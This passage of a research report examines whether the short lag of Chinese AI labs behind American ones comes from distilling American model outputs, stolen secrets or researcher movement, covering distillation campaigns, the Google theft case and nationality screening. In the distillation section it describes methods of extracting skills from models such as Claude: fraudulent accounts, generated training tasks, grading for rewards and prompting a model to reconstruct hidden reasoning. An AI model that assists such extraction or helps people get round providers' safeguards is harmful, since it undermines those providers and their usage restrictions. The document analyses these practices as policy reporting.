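A Chinese lab can benefit from o1 without knowing how OpenAI built it, by training on o1's answers. The short lag could therefore be due to distillation rather than leaked secrets.

### How a skill spreads without its method

A lab that wants its model to fix software bugs could send a few hundred thousand bugs to a stronger American model, keep the repairs that pass automatic tests, and train on them. The replies would not reveal how the American lab taught its model to fix bugs. But even if that lab vetted every employee and isolated its servers, an ordinary customer could still copy the skill this way.

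Outputs can even replace part of a secret recipe for reinforcement learning, the choice of tasks and the scoring of answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rival labs using its Claude models for both. Some requests generated tens of thousands of training tasks, and others had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as the reward.

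Distillation is more limited than a leak, though. It cannot begin until the American model is available to customers, while a spy could pass on a method months earlier. It also has to start again with each new model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, the Chinese lab redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

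Hiding a model's reasoning is one kind of secrecy that does hinder distillation, because a student model learns much less from a bare answer to a hard problem than from the steps that led to it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek responded by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have produced it. This reconstruction may differ from the model's actual reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic made reasoning harder to extract by adding a safeguard that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

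### The allegations

OpenAI began raising the matter privately with officials soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to disguise what it was doing, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic published the first detailed figures. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

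Anthropic said in a letter to two senior senators dated 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That is an average of about 640,000 a day.

| Lab | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Main skills sought | Disclosed |
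|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, vision | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent tasks, software engineering | June 2026 |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and American officials and companies say the labs got around such restrictions with false accounts and resellers.

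The US government took up the accusation in April. In a White House memo quoted by Lawfare, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He argued that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

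The most detailed government account is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 8 September. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

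### How far to trust the figures

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, put the total at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. This is the sum of the figures Anthropic disclosed in February and June, so it adds no new evidence. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* calls the counts provider-reported allegations that nobody has independently verified.

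Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and in the same post it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. Its counts measure how much the labs collected, not how much they trained on or how much their models improved.

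The agencies say in the advisory that distillation helped train DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which were released in December 2024 and January 2025. But some of the American models they list as sources, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude, came out later. Outputs from those models could have been used only to train updated versions of V3 and R1, or their successors. Outputs from the GPT-4 models on the list could have helped train the originals.

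The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar limit. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than two months before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable 5's outputs could have influenced the last stages of Kimi K3's training but hardly the months of work before them.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, though DeepSeek had presented the figure as covering only the final training run. SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no cost estimate of their own and no direct evidence for their judgement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

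Some evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in November 2024 that they had chosen about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data in languages other than Chinese.

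These papers show conclusively that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. But they describe small projects done openly, so they cannot confirm the far larger secret campaigns that Anthropic describes.

A model's writing style can also hint at its training data. Epoch AI describes work that compares the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on DeepSeek's data.

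### The replies and the law

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory the next day as groundless. It called distillation a common practice, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said the allegations had no legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

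DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Labs need no one else's permission to do that, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

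The ministry's charge of double standards is stronger on data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission.

Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. American officials argue that some distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, and Commerce Department staff made this argument to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice, said it was open to acting against real theft, and made no firm commitments. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish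 ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

In January eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that supports distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories. But Reuters found no official instruction to distil American models, and this evidence falls well short of showing that the state directs the campaigns to do so.

### How much distillation saves

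The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI. It starts from an experiment in which DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to imitate its own model, R1. Active parameters are those a model uses on each token, and the other columns show the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Active parameters | Olympiad qualifying exam (AIME) | Competition problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
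|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched a teacher five times its size on the competition problems but scored 22 points lower than the teacher on the science questions. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score at least a hundredfold on the competition problems but only several-fold on the science questions. Results from a single benchmark can therefore greatly overstate the power of distillation.

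Epoch AI then looked for cases where a student model kept most of its teacher's abilities across many tests. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models seem, from their speed, to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, but voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

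From these cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. It calls the evidence patchy because one case is measured in tokens and another in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. DeepSeek also had full access to its own teacher model and all its reasoning, so a rival that sees only the final answers would probably get a smaller reduction.

The amounts Anthropic alleges are large enough to matter for some labs. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's skills to the smaller models. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, and Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Lambert thinks that amount could meaningfully improve post-training. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion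 tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the amount used in V3's main training. Claude's outputs alone are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though DeepSeek may have taken more from other American models.

Lambert also argues that distillation cannot fully explain reasoning models. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well. A lab can buy tasks and grades from a stronger model, but it still has to build the training environments and run its own model's attempts on its own chips. So even a lab that distils heavily needs the engineering skill and compute that are central to the other explanations.

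Under the formula used above, a tenfold American advantage in compute produces a lag of about ten months. If distillation cuts the compute a Chinese lab needs by a factor of three, the remaining 3.3-fold gap produces a lag of a little over five months. Distillation would then be worth about five months, similar to the value of a secret in the earlier example. Measured lags of four to eight months are consistent with the five-month lag, but they would be equally consistent with a smaller compute gap and no distillation.

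A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The timing supports the second view. On SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's capability scores, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the distillation campaigns that the agencies date from late 2024, and the lead grew during the campaigns' first year. But Chinese labs may have trained on American outputs earlier, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP says the scores cannot be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of other factors.

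### What followed by December 2026

The April memo promised that the government would share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate against them, but writers in Lawfare found these measures underwhelming. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, writing that sanctions and the Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to listed organisations without a licence, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

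Zhou reports that, as of October, the government had not used the Entity List against Chinese open-weight developers over distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, and urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the theft of American AI models. Other members of Congress had proposed a milder bipartisan bill in October, which would develop federal guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, partly because of the distillation allegations. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three China measures to the annual defence bill, but all three concerned chips and chipmaking equipment,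 according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The companies acted faster than Congress. Anthropic added new safeguards, and OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. The September advisory encouraged providers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Honest customers could get worse answers too, because a business with heavy, repetitive usage can look much like a distiller.

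The first sign of an effect came from Z.ai, which missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Z.ai did release a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing one.

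If the source is right, Z.ai depended on American outputs enough for their loss to disrupt its schedule. But this account comes from one anonymous source, who also expected a new American rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. That rule, which took effect on 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects the safeguards to first slow post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagships. He expects the computing limits to mainly affect pretraining for the flagships.

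## Known thefts of AI secrets and the debate over Chinese-born researchers

Distillation lets a rival copy only what a lab sells. The methods used to build the product can leak through a hacked server or an employee, and Aschenbrenner worried most about these leaks. Little is publicly known about them, and no public case shows a frontier training method reaching a Chinese lab.

### The Google case

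The best-documented theft case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who moved to the United States in 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, uploaded between spring 2022 and spring 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

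The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Such software makes training cheaper, so it partly fits the definition of an algorithmic secret. But the department mentions no model design, data mixture or reinforcement learning recipe. All 105 documents would have helped a Chinese lab build a data centre, but they would have been little help in training a better model.

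Ding was meanwhile talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google's offices. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, after learning that he had publicly pitched Zhisuan to investors.

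A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. The espionage law requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit, but Chhabria had ruled earlier that the government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. The charges covered Ding's uploads, which ended in April 2023, and the judge saw no proof of such intent before that autumn, when Ding was seeking to work with state bodies and applied to a Shanghai talent programme.

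On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. By comparison, another California engineer got 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts against Ding, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

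The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to it in October. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

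Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and his defence team later described Zhisuan as defunct. The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors replied that the files would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. They may be right about the files' value, but there is no public evidence that any Chinese lab benefited.

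The case is stronger evidence about security. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind was perhaps the best protected of the labs, but an employee of its parent company copied files for about a year without anyone stopping him. The employee's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents.

### The OpenAI intrusion and cases without a Chinese link

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI came closer to training methods. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article that relied on two unnamed people. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff that April but not the public, because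 the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either. They thought the hacker was acting alone, without links to any foreign state, and so did not treat the intrusion as a national-security matter.

OpenAI may have been right about that, but no law enforcement agency investigated at the time. Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. The company says his security concerns played no part in it.

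| Case | Material | Known link to China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of model design | None |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of the first Llama model, which someone posted online | None |
| Google (Ding), 2022–23 | Chip, network and cluster designs | Ding's own start-up |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files (alleged) | None; the researcher had accepted a job at OpenAI |
| Google, charged in 2026 | Phone-processor secrets (alleged) | None; prosecutors allege transfers to Iran |
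| Mercor, 2026 | Training data | None established |

American labs also worry about losing secrets to each other, as the xAI case shows. xAI alleged in a lawsuit that a researcher copied files onto his own devices three days before he resigned, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. The company found the copying 17 days later in a routine review of security logs. The suit did not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that the researcher ever worked there. The 2026 Google case involves three Iranian nationals and the processor in Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026), so it has no bearing on model training.

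### How much the silence proves

Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that good spies don't get caught, and known cases give that argument some support. Google found out about Ding largely because he advertised himself to investors, and the public learned of the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after it happened. Theodore Hall, a physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, avoided public exposure until the 1990s.

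The silence is weak evidence against a single theft but stronger evidence against many. If each successful theft has a one-in-five chance of becoming public within three years, a single theft would stay hidden 80% of the time, while ten unrelated thefts would all stay hidden only 11% of the time. If the chance of exposure is one in twenty, ten thefts would all stay hidden 60% of the time. The silence is therefore compatible with one or two well-run operations, and it counts against widespread careless theft only if exposure is fairly common.

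Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly complained about Chinese rivals using distillation, but not about them stealing methods, even though several Chinese labs publish detailed reports on how they train their models. This is only modest evidence against large-scale theft of methods, since a lab that recognised its own work in those reports might still keep quiet.

### Who the researchers are

Because people carry methods in their heads, debate about theft soon turns to Chinese researchers. That label can refer to at least three things: citizenship, birthplace or ancestry. A researcher born in Beijing who has become an American is no longer a Chinese citizen even under Chinese law, which does not recognise dual nationality. A researcher born in California to Chinese parents is Chinese only by ancestry.

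The most-used statistics classify researchers by the country where they took their first degree, not by birthplace or citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used this method to study researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, and 18% in the United States. The Star likewise says that China produces almost half the world's top AI researchers. Among top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States. Many of the 38% may now be American citizens, so that figure is not the share of Chinese nationals.

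Public data do not give the share for each frontier lab. But when Meta set up its superintelligence team in June 2025, seven of the 11 new researchers it announced had earned their first degree in China.

Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced 100 top researchers with Chinese first degrees who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that around 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 had stayed. But more people now build careers in China. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working there rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022.

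Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had been at an American institution, most of them for only a year. Few can have learned DeepSeek's methods by working at an American lab, though one well-placed person would be enough to bring a method back.

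Other firms have hired more directly. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Meta. All of this is lawful. A lab in California can sue over copied files, but the state does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

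### The case for treating some staff as a higher risk

The security argument has three parts, and each applies to a different group.

Chinese officials can put pressure on researchers' relatives in China. American prosecutors have brought cases over a campaign known as Fox Hunt, in which people acting for China pressed families to make wanted emigrants return. The risk depends on family ties, so it can be greater for a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai than for a Chinese citizen with no close relatives in China. Intelligence services can also identify vulnerable people through hacking. Situational Awareness lists a state hacking operation that stole 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and such files record relatives and debts.

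The US Department of Justice says that Chinese state talent programmes give researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space in exchange for passing on what they know. In his application to one, Ding promised to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. But the programmes also recruit people with no Chinese background. Charles Lieber, the American-born former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was convicted in 2021 of lying about his part in one.

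China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far it reaches in practice, particularly abroad. The law is the only part of the argument that depends on nationality.

### Law, lost talent and the China Initiative

The law limits how far an American lab could act on the argument. According to The Star, federal and California law bar OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. The rules on birthplace and ancestry are especially strict. Federal law also protects many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. Ding was a permanent resident when he took the files. Export rules sometimes require a licence before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, but they exempt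 permanent residents, so they would not have stopped him either.

The more practical objection to excluding Chinese-born researchers is the loss of talent. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the work needs "the best and brightest minds" and that this brings some risk. If more than a third of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, a broad exclusion would shrink the American AI workforce and could expand China's.

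In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and other cases linked to China. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in late 2021. Only 19 involved the law on economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and many of the others concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. About a quarter of the cases had ended in convictions, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in February 2022. It said it had found no sign that bias drove the cases, but that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

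The conviction rate understates the programme's results a little, since many cases were still open when the reporters counted. Its effect on scientists is better documented. Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though the survey drew on volunteers, who may have been more worried than their colleagues. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75% after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The programme cannot account for all of the increase, because Chinese universities were also recruiting hard and the pandemic disrupted careers.

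The most famous warning against driving out Chinese-born researchers is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The United States let him go to China in 1955, and he led its missile programme.

Ding's case raised the question of fairness again. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the charges stand, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

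### New restrictions in both countries

In 2025 OpenAI tightened access without mentioning nationality. The Financial Times reported in July that the company had limited discussion of sensitive projects to staff cleared for them, moved some technology onto computers with no internet connection and added fingerprint checks. Anthropic's September 2025 restrictions on Chinese-owned companies applied to customers, but its language also affected staff. A second researcher named Yao Shunyu, who left for Google DeepMind that autumn and stayed in the United States, said that Anthropic's anti-China statements were about 40% of his reason for leaving.

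Washington has been less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party ties or in critical fields, but in August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September his administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology firms use to hire skilled foreigners of every nationality. House Republicans also proposed cutting off federal funds to scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left the measure out of the defence bill it passed that December. The October 2026 sanctions instead punished companies that the State Department linked to Ding's theft.

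China also restricts travel by some of its AI researchers and entrepreneurs. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading figures in both groups to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Other reports said DeepSeek had taken the passports of some staff. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred the founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. These restrictions make it harder for American labs to recruit from China and suggest that the Chinese government thinks its researchers know things worth protecting.

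### What screening by nationality would catch

Suppose that 2,000 people at a lab, 600 of them Chinese nationals, can see important secrets. At the rate Dean assumed for 2024, one in 200, ten of the 2,000 would be compromised. If each of the ten independently had a 30% chance of passing on any given secret, there would be a 97% chance that the secret leaked (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

Now suppose the lab removes every Chinese national. The result depends on how many of the ten hold Chinese nationality, which nobody knows.

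| Chinese nationals among the ten | Honest staff removed | Compromised staff who remain | Chance that the secret still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (same risk as other staff) | 597 | 7 | 92% |
| 6 (3.5 times the risk) | 594 | 4 | 76% |
| 10 (all of them) | 590 | 0 | 0% |

Even if nationality is a strong warning sign, as in the middle row, the lab loses 99 honest people for each compromised one it removes, and the secret still leaks three times out of four. Screening by nationality works well only if nearly every compromised person is a Chinese national. The Manhattan Project, from which Dean took his rate, gives little reason to expect that. Hall was born in New York, and Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy at Los Alamos, was a German-born British citizen, so a ban on Soviet nationals would have caught neither. China may rely more on its own citizens than the Soviet Union did, because far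 more Chinese citizens work in American labs than Soviet citizens did.

The people removed also take what they know with them. If one in 50 of the 594 joined a Chinese lab as a result, that would be about 12 people, twice the number of compromised staff the removals had caught. The two losses are not equal, because what former staff know would go out of date, while a spy who stays can keep reporting.

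Limiting access to each secret works better under the same assumptions. If only 50 of the 2,000 know a given method, and they are no more likely than anyone else to be compromised, the chance that it leaks falls to about 7%, and the lab doesn't have to dismiss anyone. The true figure would be higher because an intelligence service would target those 50. The lab would therefore need to check each of them for pressure, debts and undisclosed jobs. Such checks might have caught Ding, who hid from Google that he held posts at two Chinese companies.

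## What Chinese developers say about inventing and imitating

The people who build Chinese models have described their work in interviews, talks and papers. They are unlikely to admit using stolen methods, since an admission could bring prosecution or American sanctions, so their silence on the subject proves little. Their remarks about what their labs lack are more useful, because most of them had reasons to hide these shortcomings.

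Many of the statements come from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an English translation, cut to about half the original length.

| Speaker | Position when he spoke | Occasion | Reason to shade his account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of DeepSeek | Interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves, 2023 and 2024 | Attracting researchers |
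| Tang Jie | Founder and chief scientist of Zhipu | Beijing summit | Pleasing investors, winning state support |
| Lin Junyang | Technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | Beijing summit | Explaining why Qwen trails |
| Yao Shunyu | Tencent's chief AI scientist, formerly of OpenAI | Beijing summit | Showing that his new employer can catch up |
| Yang Zhilin | Chief executive of Moonshot | Beijing summit | Promoting the Kimi models |
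| Zhu Wenjia | A head of post-training at ByteDance | Award ceremony for young researchers, December 2026 | Recruitment, fear of sanctions |
| Zhang Chi | Former ByteDance researcher, now at Peking University | Podcast, 2026 | Few commercial reasons, but he knew one lab |

### Claims of invention

Liang ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, before he founded DeepSeek in 2023. In the July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that people often put China a year or two behind the United States, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He thought most Chinese companies were used to following, and he wanted DeepSeek to contribute inventions.

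Liang's main example was multi-head latent attention. He said a young researcher had studied how attention designs had evolved and thought of an alternative, and a team then spent months getting it to work. He also said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from overseas. That may be true of V2, but Zegart and Johnston found that some researchers on DeepSeek's papers had.

This story helps DeepSeek recruit, and Liang said in the same interview that hard problems attract the best people. State pressure is less likely to have influenced him. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report, describes officials inviting him to a policy symposium only in January 2025, six months after the interview. He also made some unflattering remarks, calling V2 "quite ordinary" by American standards and estimating that the best Chinese labs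 needed four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a fourfold handicap amounts to a lag of about six months. A month earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted that American secrets would be worth a factor of 10 to 100. Liang's fourfold figure is a guess, because he could not see inside OpenAI. It also describes 2024, while Aschenbrenner's was a forecast. Liang's is the only estimate of the gap in methods that any of these speakers gave.

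Other developers point to published work, which outsiders can check. At the summit Yang described QK-Clip, which kept training stable when Moonshot used the Muon optimiser on its trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Zhu listed ByteDance's open-source VeRL software for reinforcement learning, which many other developers now use. The full text of his speech is in ITHome's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), a Chinese report on why ByteDance's AI division, Seed, does not distil.

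Nearly all of these inventions make models cheaper or easier to train. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* argues that even the most inventive Chinese labs mostly use their innovations to build products that imitate American ones. A person it describes as familiar with the matter said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

Liang gave Yu (2023) a slightly different account in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He said that GPT-3 had made the direction clear in 2020, and High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips the following year. But he also said that High-Flyer began hiring for DeepSeek only in late 2022, when ChatGPT was becoming popular. On either account, DeepSeek took its direction from an American product that was public.

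### Following quickly

In 2023 Liang expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models within about a year, because OpenAI had already shown the approach and the models were based on published papers and code. He said copying was cheap because a lab could train a model in a few attempts, while research cost more because it needed many experiments and comparisons.

Yao made a similar point at the summit about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from bulk text. He said it is hard, but Chinese teams are confident of working it out "within a few months or some period of time" once somebody has proved it possible. Few people in China want to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists, which he blamed on the business climate and a later start than OpenAI's.

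Yao, who works at Tencent, named his former employer OpenAI as the company most likely to produce the next big change of method. He nonetheless thought it quite likely that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes an estimate of "less than 20%" to the speakers as a group, but Lin is the only one who gives a number in ChinaTalk's translation.

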